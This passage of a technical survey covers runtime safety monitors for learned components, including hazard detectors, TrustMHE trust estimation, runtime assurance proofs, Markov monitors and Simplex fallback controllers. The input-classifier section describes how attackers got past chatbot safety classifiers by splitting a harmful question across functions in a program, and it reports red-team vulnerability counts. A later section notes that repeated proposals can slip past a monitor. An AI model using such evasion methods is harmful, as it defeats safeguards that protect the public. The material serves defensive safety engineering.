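One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent from one image to the next, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million while still detecting 86% of hazards, and about 99% of alarms would be correct. The actual benefit is much smaller because successive images are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause the next. Waiting also delays the response to a real hazard.

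### Detectors in closed loop

Detection scores on stored images do not show what happens when alarms change a machine's behaviour, but tests on robots come closer. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applied a Mahalanobis detector to two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The tests covered six real tasks, with about 80 runs per model on each. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.58 for the other on a task with cups. Detection is difficult partly because a robot in an unfamiliar state may still succeed, so *VLA-FAIL* paired the detector with a check on whether successive plans agree. The precision–recall scores measure how well alarms predicted failure, not how much an intervention would have helped.

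*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested two safety wrappers around a learned driving planner, SparseDriveV2, in a simulator. The planner completed 63.8% of 160 routes on its own, 46.3% with a monitor that slowed the car whenever the planner's scores for its candidate paths showed uncertainty, and 48.8% with a wrapper that consulted a language model after detecting an anomaly. On the half of the routes designed to be unfamiliar, where the uncertainty monitor should help most, it cut the completion rate from 52.5% to 32.5%. The driving score, which gives credit for partial completion and subtracts penalties for infractions, rose slightly with the uncertainty monitor, from 66.7 to 67.6. The developers of a competing system implemented both wrappers and ran each route once, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a loss of 15 to 17.5 percentage points is large.

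In one run, a pedestrian was standing in the lane. To suppress false alarms, the uncertainty monitor required a warning to last for three consecutive updates. The warning in this run was correct but too short, so it was suppressed, and the car hit the pedestrian. Because the monitor used the planner's own scores, it could not give a sustained warning when the planner was confident and wrong.

The same experiments suggest that repairing inputs is more promising than reacting to uncertainty. A rule-based checker that rejected unsafe paths reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but success fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car had no good alternative to braking. The developers then improved the checker's input by comparing camera and laser measurements and using a vision-language model to add missed objects and remove false ones. Success rose to 74.0% and collisions fell to 0.050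 per route. This is the closest tested system to the scheme from Ullrich and colleagues, but the repaired input went to the checker rather than the planner, and the repairs relied on current sensor data, which a car that has lost perception does not have.

### Input classifiers for language models

A company that runs a chatbot has a similar problem. Nearly all prompts are harmless, but a few users ask for help with something like a chemical weapon. An *input classifier* is a model that checks each prompt before the chatbot answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It works like the detector in the motorway example, except that it triggers a refusal instead of substituting an imagined scene. Developers train it on examples of harmful prompts, so it does not have to rely on unfamiliarity to detect them. Unlike a failed camera, however, users can adapt by rewriting their prompts until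 one gets through.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic combined an input classifier with a second classifier for the chatbot's replies. The company first set limits on false alarms for several sets of harmless prompts, then chose the thresholds that detected the most attacks within those limits. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

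Attackers got around the input classifier by splitting a harmful question into pieces that looked harmless on their own. One prompt scattered the question's words across several functions in a computer program and told the chatbot to put them together and answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced both classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the prompt and then continuously judges the reply in light of the prompt as the chatbot writes it. A later version runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

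The detection rate of such systems depends on how hard people try to get past them. Anthropic paid testers to attack these systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
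| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The middle row is weak evidence on its own, because only about four vulnerabilities would be expected in that many queries at the older rate. The two newer systems together had 7 vulnerabilities, compared with about 15 expected at the older rate. That difference is harder to attribute to luck, although the questions and rewards changed for the last test. Expert testers outside the paid programme found ways to defeat the two-stage system on most of the questions, with substantial effort and automated tools.

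The final version adds a classifier that uses the chatbot's own internal activations. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack that obtained fully detailed answers to all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic with blocking turned off, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. By the base-rate formula, if 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system detected 95% of those, about 1 flag in 5 would be correct, compared with about 1 in 40 at the earlier rate of 0.38%.

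### Learning to cancel a disturbance

Blocking or replacing an input is feed-forward only in a loose sense. In the strict sense, a controller predicts the effect of a disturbance and acts to cancel it. The cruise controller with a map predicted that the hill would slow the car by 5 metres per second and computed the throttle needed to offset the slowdown. A learned component can be used in the same way if it predicts the size of a disturbance accurately enough for a controller to cancel it.

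*Feedback-error learning*, a method from 1987, grew out of theories of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that refines movement. According to *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020), nerve fibres carry error signals into the cerebellum, where these signals weaken the connections that were active about a tenth of a second earlier. In the engineering version, a feedback controller runs the machine at first, and its corrections serve as the error signal for training a feed-forward network. The feed-forward command gradually becomes the main one, according to *Bioinspired composite learning control under discontinuous friction for industrial robots* (2022).

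The car with the trailer shows why this works. In the case without delay, feed-forward supplied a throttle of 25 and feedback with K = 9 added 5.49. If the controller adds that correction to its feed-forward setting for the next trip over the same hill, it starts at 30.49 and feedback adds only 0.67. On the third trip it starts at 31.16, close to the 31.25 the car needs. A network can generalise these corrections to other hills.

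Drones are a harder test because, near the ground, the air from the rotors pushes back in ways that are difficult to describe with equations. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) keeps the standard equations of flight and trains a network to predict only the extra force. The controller uses ordinary feedback to compute the desired force from the position and velocity errors, then subtracts the network's prediction. In landing tests, this reduced the height error from 0.13 metres to zero. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, where the airflow changes abruptly, the height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres.

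Feedback is still necessary because the prediction is never exact and small errors accumulate. A constant unexplained acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared would carry a drone 10 metres off course in ten seconds. With feedback, the same error produces only a small constant offset.

The learned term also needs a limit. The extra force depends on the motor speeds, and the controller chooses the motor speeds using the predicted force, so a network that overreacts to small changes can destabilise the loop. Shi and colleagues used *spectral normalisation*, which rescales the weights in each layer so that the network's output can change at most L times as much as its input. They proved that the combined position and velocity error then shrinks to at most

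ε / (k − L·ρ),

where ε is the largest prediction error, k is the weakest feedback gain and ρ limits how much the motor commands change between steps, relative to the combined error. If ε is 1 and k is 5, the bound is 0.25 when L·ρ is 1 and 2 when L·ρ is 4.5. At 5 there is no bound. Without the normalisation, the drone could crash.

The proof takes ε as given. Spectral normalisation prevents abrupt changes in the network's prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong, and the training data came from a single manual flight of about six minutes. The guarantee therefore holds only in conditions where the engineer can justify a value of ε.

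*WAND* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to wind. A trained network takes the last ten readings of a drone's thrust, orientation, acceleration and velocity and estimates how strongly the wind is accelerating it. The controller subtracts this estimate to compensate for the wind, and a learned navigation policy also uses it to choose a path between obstacles. In real flights among obstacles and fans, the drone reached its goal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 when only the controller used the estimate. Two existing navigation systems succeeded in 10 and 11. If giving the policy the estimate made no difference, a gap as large as that between 18 and 13 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

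The simulations give clearer evidence. In a crosswind of 7.5 metres per second, compensation alone succeeded in 60% of flights when the wind blew from one side and in none when it blew from the other. The full system succeeded in all 40 flights. Cancelling the wind's average push was not enough when the planned path left no room for error on the downwind side.

Tang and colleagues limit the acceleration that the policy can request, but they apply the limit before subtracting the wind estimate, so the learned compensation is not limited. Other designs are more restrictive. In *GustPilot* (2026), the learned policy only sets velocity targets within fixed bounds, and a conventional feedback loop handles the gusts. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), Kombo, Haseli and colleagues keep the main model of the drone fixed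 during flight and learn only a small correction to it. These restrictions are useful because a poorly configured network can make the control loop diverge, as one did in the wind tests of *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025).

### What feed-forward misses

Feed-forward protection can respond only to what it measures. A camera image of black ice may look like any other winter road, so an input check would pass it and the planner would steer as it does on tarmac. Similarly, the wind estimator infers the wind from the drone's own motion, so it cannot anticipate a gust on the far side of a gap.

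A feed-forward scheme also cannot check whether its action worked. After the motorway planner stops for an imagined merging car, nothing checks whether the car existed or the stop was safe. If the hazard database is wrong, the wrapper will repeat the mistake the next time perception is lost, and will keep doing so until developers examine the stored data. Feedback-error learning avoids this problem only because its feedback controller keeps measuring the remaining error.

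Measuring the result is not always enough to detect a near miss. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car records a clearance of more than 2 metres and detects no problem. To recognise the near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

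## Observers that estimate when a learned component can be trusted

An input check runs before a learned component acts, so it cannot catch errors on inputs that look normal. A wrapper can catch some of these errors afterwards by comparing the component's outputs with what happened. For example, if a network predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on and the cyclist turns left, the wrapper can detect the error even if the camera images looked normal. In their article on data control, Ullrich and colleagues suggest treating safety and reliability as unmeasured states and reconstructing them from a component's inputs and outputs, much as the cruise controller's observer estimated the slope from the throttle and the speedometer.

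### Reliability as a hidden state

The proposed monitor stores recent inputs and outputs and checks whether the relationship between them still matches the development data. It can also apply limits that experts supply, such as the top speed of a pedestrian. It uses only inputs and outputs because engineers may not be able to read or interpret a network's internal states. Some training methods encourage a network to keep different factors, such as the shape and colour of an object, in separate internal variables, but not every architecture meets the requirements of these methods.

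Unlike the slope, reliability has no equation linking it to the measurements, so the engineer has to choose a measure of error. The estimate can be interpreted only in terms of that measure.

Predictors are the easiest learned components to monitor, because the correct answer becomes known later. If a car's network predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds, the car can check the prediction against its sensor data two seconds later. If the prediction was wrong, the planner should be more cautious, whether the network made a mistake or the cyclist broke the traffic rules. A component that assesses loan applications is much harder to monitor this way, because the correct answer may not be known for years.

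### Moving horizon estimation

*Moving horizon estimation* finds a plant's state and parameters by fitting a model to a window of recent measurements. In its simplest form, the estimator looks at each step for the values that minimise

Σ (y(j) − ŷ(j))²,

where y(j) is the measurement at step j, ŷ(j) is the model's output for that step, and the sum covers the last N steps. The estimator can also respect known limits, such as a gain that cannot be negative. At the next step, the window moves forward and the estimator solves the problem again. Model predictive control does the reverse, optimising a sequence of future inputs.

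In the example of the car with the trailer, the earlier observer assumed a gain of 1 and therefore estimated a hill twice as steep as the real one. An observer that uses a window of readings can estimate the gain as well. Suppose the window contains two settled readings, 15 metres per second at a throttle of 25 and 19 at a throttle of 30. Fitting y = g·u + d gives g = (19 − 15)/(30 − 25) = 0.8 and d = 15 − 0.8·25 = −5, which are the true values. If the throttle had stayed at 25 throughout, many combinations of g and d would have fitted equally well.

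This method does not transfer directly to a neural network. The car's model has two numbers to correct, whereas a network may have millions of weights, and retraining takes far longer than one control step.

### How TrustMHE works

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, leave the network unchanged and estimate a single number, ω, between 0 and 1. Their method, TrustMHE, uses ω to blend the learned component with a simpler fallback:

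f = ω·f_AI + (1 − ω)·f_fallback.

Ullrich and colleagues tested the method on a car that predicts the movement of other road users and plans its own path accordingly. The learned predictor, Motion Transformer, gives six possible paths for each road user, with a confidence for each. The fallback assumes that vehicles maintain their forward speed and steering rate, which works well over short periods. They rejected a more cautious fallback, which treats everyone else as stationary and keeps a wide distance, because it would barely let the car move.

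To score the predictor, TrustMHE goes back T steps to an earlier set of predictions and compares them with the paths that road users actually took. For N road users with K predicted paths each, the score is

d = (1/(N·K)) · Σ c·e,

where e is the average distance between a predicted path and the real one over the window, c is the confidence in that path, and the sum covers every path of every road user. The usual benchmark scores count only the best of the six paths, so they overlook a wrong path to which the network assigned high confidence. The planner takes all six into account, so the score does too.

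The update is

ω(t) = 0.25·ω(t − 1) + 0.75·2/(1 + eᵈ),

where e in this formula is the constant 2.718. The fraction 2/(1 + eᵈ) is 1 when there is no error and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The factor of 0.25, which the method calls momentum, carries over part of the previous estimate.

If ω starts at 1 and the error score is 1, the fraction is 0.54 and ω falls to 0.25 + 0.75·0.54 = 0.65. If the score stays at 1, ω falls to 0.57 at the next step and then approaches 0.54. Once the score returns to 0, ω recovers to 0.89 in one step and 0.97 in two.

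Dividing by K and N makes the score d less sensitive to misses. If the six confidences add up to 1, dividing by K makes d one-sixth of the confidence-weighted average miss, so a score of 1 corresponds to a miss of about 6 metres. Dividing by N lowers the score further. If the network misses one car by 6 metres and predicts nine others perfectly, d is 0.1 and ω settles at 0.95. The planner then still relies almost entirely on the network, even for the car it mispredicts. A separate ω for each road user would avoid this.

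The planner tries many slightly different control sequences and gives each a cost, which is higher if its own car would come close to other traffic. TrustMHE calculates this traffic cost separately for each predictor and blends the two costs, rather than blending the predicted positions. If the network predicts that another car will turn left and the fallback predicts that it will go straight on, driving close to either predicted position raises the cost. Averaging the positions would put the other car somewhere in between, where neither predictor places it.

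### What the driving simulations showed

Ullrich and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator on overtaking, junction and urban scenarios, with conservative, balanced and aggressive planner settings. The simulation continued after a crash, so a single run could include several crashes. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if TrustMHE had no effect.

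| Measure | Without TrustMHE | With TrustMHE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 144 | 720 | |
| Mean crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 | 0.00003 |
| Runs without a crash | 36% | 51% | 0.002 |
| Average progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% | 0.91 |

Mean crashes fell by 39%, and the car made as much progress as before, so it did not avoid crashes simply by driving less. About half the runs with TrustMHE still included a crash, so although the wrapper improved a system that crashed often, the study does not show that it made the system safe.

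The 720 runs combine five versions of the method, with windows of 1, 3, 5, 15 and 30 steps. Window length had no detectable effect on crashes (p = 0.74), which is surprising because it can change ω substantially. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared when the network expected it to hold a steady speed, the car is only 3 centimetres from its predicted position after one step, so a one-step window would leave ω almost at 1. Over 30 steps, the average error is 9 metres and the score for that car alone is 1.5, which would pull ω towards 0.36.

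One possible explanation is that the network's predictions often had large errors from the first step. In that case, ω may have stayed fairly constant below 1, and much of the benefit may have come from always using a second predictor. Runs with a fixed ω would have tested this, but the study compared TrustMHE only with the unmodified system. Crash counts also varied widely between runs, which could have hidden a modest effect of window length.

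Any backward-looking estimate can also fall only after predictions have gone wrong. If a driver behaves predictably for a minute and then runs a red light, the error scores are low during that minute, so ω is close to 1 when the car enters the junction. A shorter window makes ω react faster but gives errors less time to become visible. The method is better suited to lasting problems, such as a city where people drive differently from those in the training data.

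ω is also not a calibrated probability, so a value of 0.57 does not mean that 57% of predictions are correct. ω is still more informative than the output of most runtime monitors, which, according to *CUBICS* (2026), typically report only whether a constraint has been violated.

### What a monitor needs to observe

TrustMHE does not prove that its estimate is close to the truth. Such proofs start from what can be determined from the measurements, and a monitor may need to determine less than an ordinary observer. In the earlier example, the effects of the slope and the headwind could not be separated using the speedometer. A monitor can use their combined effect to decide whether the engine can hold a minimum speed, but it needs the slope itself to decide whether the handbrake will hold.

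*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a condition for runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control from a learned controller to a trusted fallback. The monitor only needs to determine whether the plant is safe. Let x be the plant's state and H a matrix that picks out the quantities in the safety limit, so that the plant is safe while every entry of H·x stays within its limit. The condition is that H·z must be zero for every change z in the state that the sensors cannot detect.

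In the example, the undetectable change is z = (1, −1), where the slope effect rises by 1 and the wind effect falls by 1. For the engine, H is (1, 1) and H·z is 0, so the monitor can estimate the required quantity, which is the sum of the two effects. For the handbrake, H is (1, 0) and H·z is 1, so the monitor cannot estimate the slope effect, which can change without being detected. Recovering the whole state is a stricter requirement because it allows no undetectable changes.

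If up to q sensors can report arbitrary wrong values, the condition must still hold after removing any 2q sensors. For example, a car with three speedometers can tolerate a faulty one because the other two agree. With only two, there is no way to tell which is right if they disagree.

Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a linear plant with otherwise noise-free readings, provided the plant can reach the states that the sensors cannot distinguish. The proof covers monitors that keep the plant safe without interrupting the learned controller during normal operation. A monitor can also keep the plant safe without meeting the condition if it switches to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings is too close to the boundary. Such a monitor will sometimes interrupt the learned controller when the plant is in no danger.

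The benefit of the weaker requirement depends on the safety limit. In a model of six mobile-phone cells, the monitor could tolerate one unreliable measurement channel when the limit covered the load on every cell or on three alternating cells, two when it covered the load on a single cell, and three when it covered only the total load.

An engineer needs the matrices A and C to check the condition. For a model fitted to data, Al-Eryani found that errors of a fraction of a per cent in these matrices could change the calculated number of tolerable channels by a factor of three. The underlying margin, which measures how clearly the remaining sensors reveal the state, changed by only about 1%. The margin is therefore more useful when the model comes from data.

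### A limit that needs no equations

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies even when nobody can write down the plant. Consider two roads that look alike to a car's sensors, one wet and one covered in black ice. Driving at 80 kilometres per hour is safe on the first and unsafe on the second. Let ᾱ be the highest acceptable probability that the monitor permits an unsafe action on the ice, and β the probability that it refuses 80 on the wet road. Let δ measure how well the monitor's data distinguish the two roads, from 0 if the data have the same distribution on both to 1 if they never overlap. Then

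ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor's decision depends only on its data, so its probability of permitting 80 can differ between the icy road and the wet road by at most δ. That probability is at most ᾱ on the ice, so it is at most ᾱ + δ on the wet road. If ᾱ is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the monitor must refuse 80 on at least 89% of harmless wet roads. A larger network or more training cannot improve on this, because the limit comes from the data that reach the monitor.

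The engineer can change what data the car collects, for instance by adding a road thermometer or having the car brake briefly to test its grip. Such a test helps only if its results differ between the two roads. The engineer can also have the car drive at a speed that is safe on both roads, stay off the road in freezing weather, or hand over to the fallback.

A monitor is more likely to let an unsafe proposal through when the learned planner can make repeated attempts. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, and the planner keeps making new proposals until one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that one passes is 40% within 10 attempts and 92% within 50. This can happen even if the planner is not trying to defeat the monitor.

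Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the monitor compute the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the planner's proposals. The set should include only actions that are safe in every state the estimator has not ruled out. If a fixed calculation enforces this rule, the probability of a violation is at most

Γ + η,

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimator's range, and η is the remaining risk in the design-time safety proof, which includes the fallback. The learned component appears in neither term, so developers can replace it without repeating the safety argument.

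The bound makes the estimator's error rate critical, and Γ has to cover all the estimated quantities together. If an estimator gives a separate 95% interval for each of 13 quantities and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time. *CENTRY* (2026), which models AI risk as a latent state, finds a similar dependence on the monitor's error rate. Even if a controller keeps every estimated risk rating within its limit, the real risk can exceed its limit as often as the monitor misses dangerous cases. Engineers have to measure the miss rate for each system.

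### Learned Markov monitors

When no equations are available, engineers can try to learn a model for the monitor from data. One such model, a *hidden Markov model*, consists of a finite list of states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each observation in each state. For an aircraft approaching a runway, a state might combine the aircraft's distance from the runway with the position of a vehicle on the ground. The monitor receives only noisy observations of the vehicle. It uses the sequence of observations to calculate the probability of each state, and then the probability of a collision within the next h steps.

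If the probabilities in the model are wrong, the monitor may underestimate the risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with an interval. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within those intervals would give. If the true model is one of them, this estimate is never lower than the risk computed from the true probabilities.

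The intervals narrow as data accumulate. If a state has occurred N times in a new batch of data and a particular transition followed k times, the new lower bound is

(n·lower + k)/(n + N),

and the upper bound follows the same rule. Here n is the weight of the earlier interval, which the method can reduce when new data contradict that interval. Take a starting interval from 0.01 to 0.99 and n = 10. After 1,000 visits and 200 transitions, the interval runs from 0.198 to 0.208. After five visits and no transitions, it runs from 0.007 to 0.66. A plain Markov model that uses only the observed frequency would set the second probability to zero, and its monitor would treat a barely explored danger as impossible.

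Skurka and colleagues compared the plain and interval monitors in simulations of aircraft landings, a robot avoiding another robot, and a game of snakes and ladders. In one of the robot tests, the plain monitor underestimated the risk on almost half the observation sequences, usually by a small amount, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. On the smaller tests, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with one exception, and raised only modestly more false alarms. Even the ideal monitor misses some dangers because its observations are incomplete.

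The interval monitor also did better than two methods that estimate risk directly from observations without learning a model. One of them was designed for plants without randomness, so its result here is weak evidence of how well it would do on those plants.

The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers withheld some of the state variables from the learner. This broke the convergence proof's assumption that the list of states is correct. Large models were also difficult. On an aircraft model with 10,760 states, every method's results were far from the ideal monitor's, and learning on a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. On a robot model with 2,161 states, each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many machines but slower than the plain monitor's 1.8 milliseconds.

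### Observability without named quantities

For the aircraft, an engineer can list the relevant variables and use physics to decide which transitions are possible. Nobody has such a list for the internal states of a large network, even though their values are usually accessible. Anyone with the weights and the complete input can recompute all of them.

An observer can recover a language model's state from text alone if "state" means the text in the model's context window and all of that text is visible. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. The result fails when an operator adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user cannot see. The paper reports tests of 100 one-token system prompts on two models that are now old, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. The largest group of prompts that led to identical text made up about 35% of the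 total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. In a related test on GPT-2, a user prompt chosen to expose differences reduced the largest group to 1%.

Recovering a network's internal values doesn't show what they mean. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) treats a network's hidden activations as a state vector, linearises the network around a chosen input and calculates how strongly each internal direction affects the output. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) uses similar tests to estimate how many internal directions a network needs. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to Mamba, a language model with a recurrent state, and calls that state highly observable if it strongly affects the predicted words.

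All three use observability to mean influence on the output, so a direction could score highly whether or not it represented something a person could name, such as a pedestrian's speed. A monitor also needs H, the matrix in Al-Eryani's condition that turns the state into the quantity with a safety limit. An engineer can write H down for the car, but for a network someone has to find a combination of internal values that corresponds to the danger and show that it continues to do so on new inputs.

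In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) treats any such choice of internal quantities as a hypothesis. A researcher changes selected parts of a network by a measured amount, records the effect on the output and fits a map from changes to effects. The map can serve as an observer only if it also predicts the effects of changes held out of the fitting, at the size a controller will use. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, a map that added up the separate effects explained 98% of the variation in a measure of refusal on such held-out changes.

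Erramilli also compared ten observers on a small model whose true states were known, keeping the controller the same. The less accurate the observer, the larger the control error tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.95. In a separate test, a controller brought its target closer to the desired value but disturbed another state that it should have left alone. An observer that tracked only the target would not have detected the disturbance.

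## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

An estimate of risk prevents an accident only if it changes what the machine does. TrustMHE gradually gave the learned predictor less weight as its errors grew, whereas the *Simplex architecture* transfers control completely. An unverified controller runs the plant in normal operation, and a safety monitor switches between it and a simpler *fallback controller* that engineers have verified. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, for which Al-Eryani worked out what information the sensors must provide.

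### Using a component that nobody can verify

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, illustrates the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). One sorting program is fast but too complex to verify, while another, bubble sort, is slow but simple enough to verify. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if the unverified component is a person sorting by hand.

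A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody knows the correct command. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would put the plant in. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the command can go ahead, even if it is a poor one.

The Boeing 777 works on the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha writes that, under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

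Sha and colleagues introduced Simplex in 1994 to let engineers try new controllers on plants where a failure would be dangerous. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Neural networks were an obvious later use. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that engineers cannot trace a network's code to written requirements, as they do for other flight software, and proposes accepting that the network may behave unexpectedly and verifying the architecture around it. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests on real drones in which a wrapper enforced position and velocity limits on neural controllers trained to inspect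 a spacecraft.

### What the engineer has to prove

Let R be a set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the fallback is in command. R is usually smaller than the safe set, which contains every state from which some sequence of actions would avoid failure, because the fallback can produce only some of those sequences. The monitor passes the learned controller's action u only if the next state,

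F(x, u) + w,

lies in R for every disturbance w that the engineer has allowed for. Otherwise the fallback acts. If the plant starts in R, it is still in R one step later whichever controller acted, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the plant stays in R even if the network is badly trained or an attacker takes it over. As with Wan and colleagues' bound, developers can replace the network without repeating the proof. But the proof doesn't guarantee performance. If the network keeps proposing dangerous actions, the fallback will control the plant most of the time, and the plant will be safe but not very useful.

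The engineer must still prove three things. The fallback must keep the plant in R despite the assumed disturbances. The switching rule must act before the plant leaves R, even with delays and measurement errors. The learned component must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, or use computing time they need. To prevent such interference, a design that NASA has flight-tested on small drones runs independently of the unverified autopilot (Ancel, 2024).

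These methods protect only against hazards the engineer has listed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) therefore uses a formal hazard analysis to identify the safety constraints for a neural autopilot that flies in formation. The wrapper has to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

### The switching distance

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback can be full braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If half a second passes between the measurement and the braking, the car covers another 10 metres. If the sensor can also overestimate the distance by 3 metres, the monitor must switch to the fallback by the time the measured distance falls to 53 metres.

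The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Braking | Delay | Sensor error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 10 m | 3 m | 53 m |
| Same, but accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay | 46.2 m | 10.4 m | 3 m | 59.6 m |
| 20 m/s, braking at 2.5 m/s² on a wet road | 80 m | 10 m | 3 m | 93 m |
| 30 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 90 m | 15 m | 3 m | 108 m |

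The second row accounts for the half-second delay, during which the learned controller is still in command. Because the engineer assumes nothing about that controller, the calculation must allow for the worst it could do in that time. A margin of 53 metres is enough only if something outside the controller prevents it from accelerating.

Switching early gives the learned controller less room to avoid an obstacle itself. If an engineer assumes the road is always wet, the car will brake 93 metres from an obstacle even on a dry road, where 53 would be enough. The learned controller might have steered round the obstacle in the extra 40 metres. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) proposes that machines assess their current situation and capabilities instead of always assuming the worst case. The car could then use the shorter distance when it had good evidence of a dry road,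 but the safety argument would depend on the estimate of grip as well as on the brakes.

### Switching back

The half-second delay is a worst case. If the brakes act at once, then after a tenth of a second the car has slowed to 19.5 metres per second and the measured distance is 51.0 metres. The switching distance at that speed is 50.8 metres, so a monitor with a single threshold would already return control to the network. The network might then accelerate and trigger the brakes again, making the car lurch towards the obstacle.

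The lurching in this example is unpleasant, but each switch still leaves room to stop. In other plants, alternating between two controllers that are each stable can make the system unstable. Eslami and Yu address this problem by requiring a minimum average time between switches.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using a stricter threshold for switching back than for switching away. The car's monitor could wait to switch back until the measured distance exceeds the switching distance by 20 metres, or until a person confirms that the road is clear. A larger gap between the thresholds makes the controllers alternate less often but keeps the less capable one in command longer.

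### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two complete systems of this kind, which they described first in a 2025 preprint and then in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). In each system, a *hypervisor*, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, split a single chip into two domains. The "rich" domain ran the neural network under Linux, while the "safe" domain ran the monitor and the fallback. Only the safe domain could command the motors.

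The first plant was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The state x consists of two angles and their speeds, and the fallback is a conventional linear feedback controller. Since the equations of the pendulum are known, Nesti and colleagues could estimate the states from which the fallback would bring the pole back upright. They approximated this region with an ellipsoid,

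xᵀPx < 1,

where the matrix P sets its shape. The quantity xᵀPx works as an instability index that is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the boundary. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance, 0.1 is about a third of the way from the centre to the boundary.

To check the ellipsoid, they sampled its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. This is good evidence but, as they acknowledge, not a proof. The full guarantee also requires predicting the next state, because a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Their monitor tested only the current state because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was conservative. The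 problem never occurred in their experiments.

In the reported test run, someone pushed the pendulum hard. The network's response drove it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum before the network took over again. The monitor also switched if the network's command arrived late. The control period was 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the Linux domain took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving a margin of only 0.024 milliseconds.

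The second plant was a four-wheeled rover driving along 20 metres of corridor with two turns. Its wheels slipped on the floor, and no equations covered every hazard it might meet. The monitor therefore used distances from a lidar, a laser scanner, to define three zones around the rover. The fallback limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers chose the zones by experiment.

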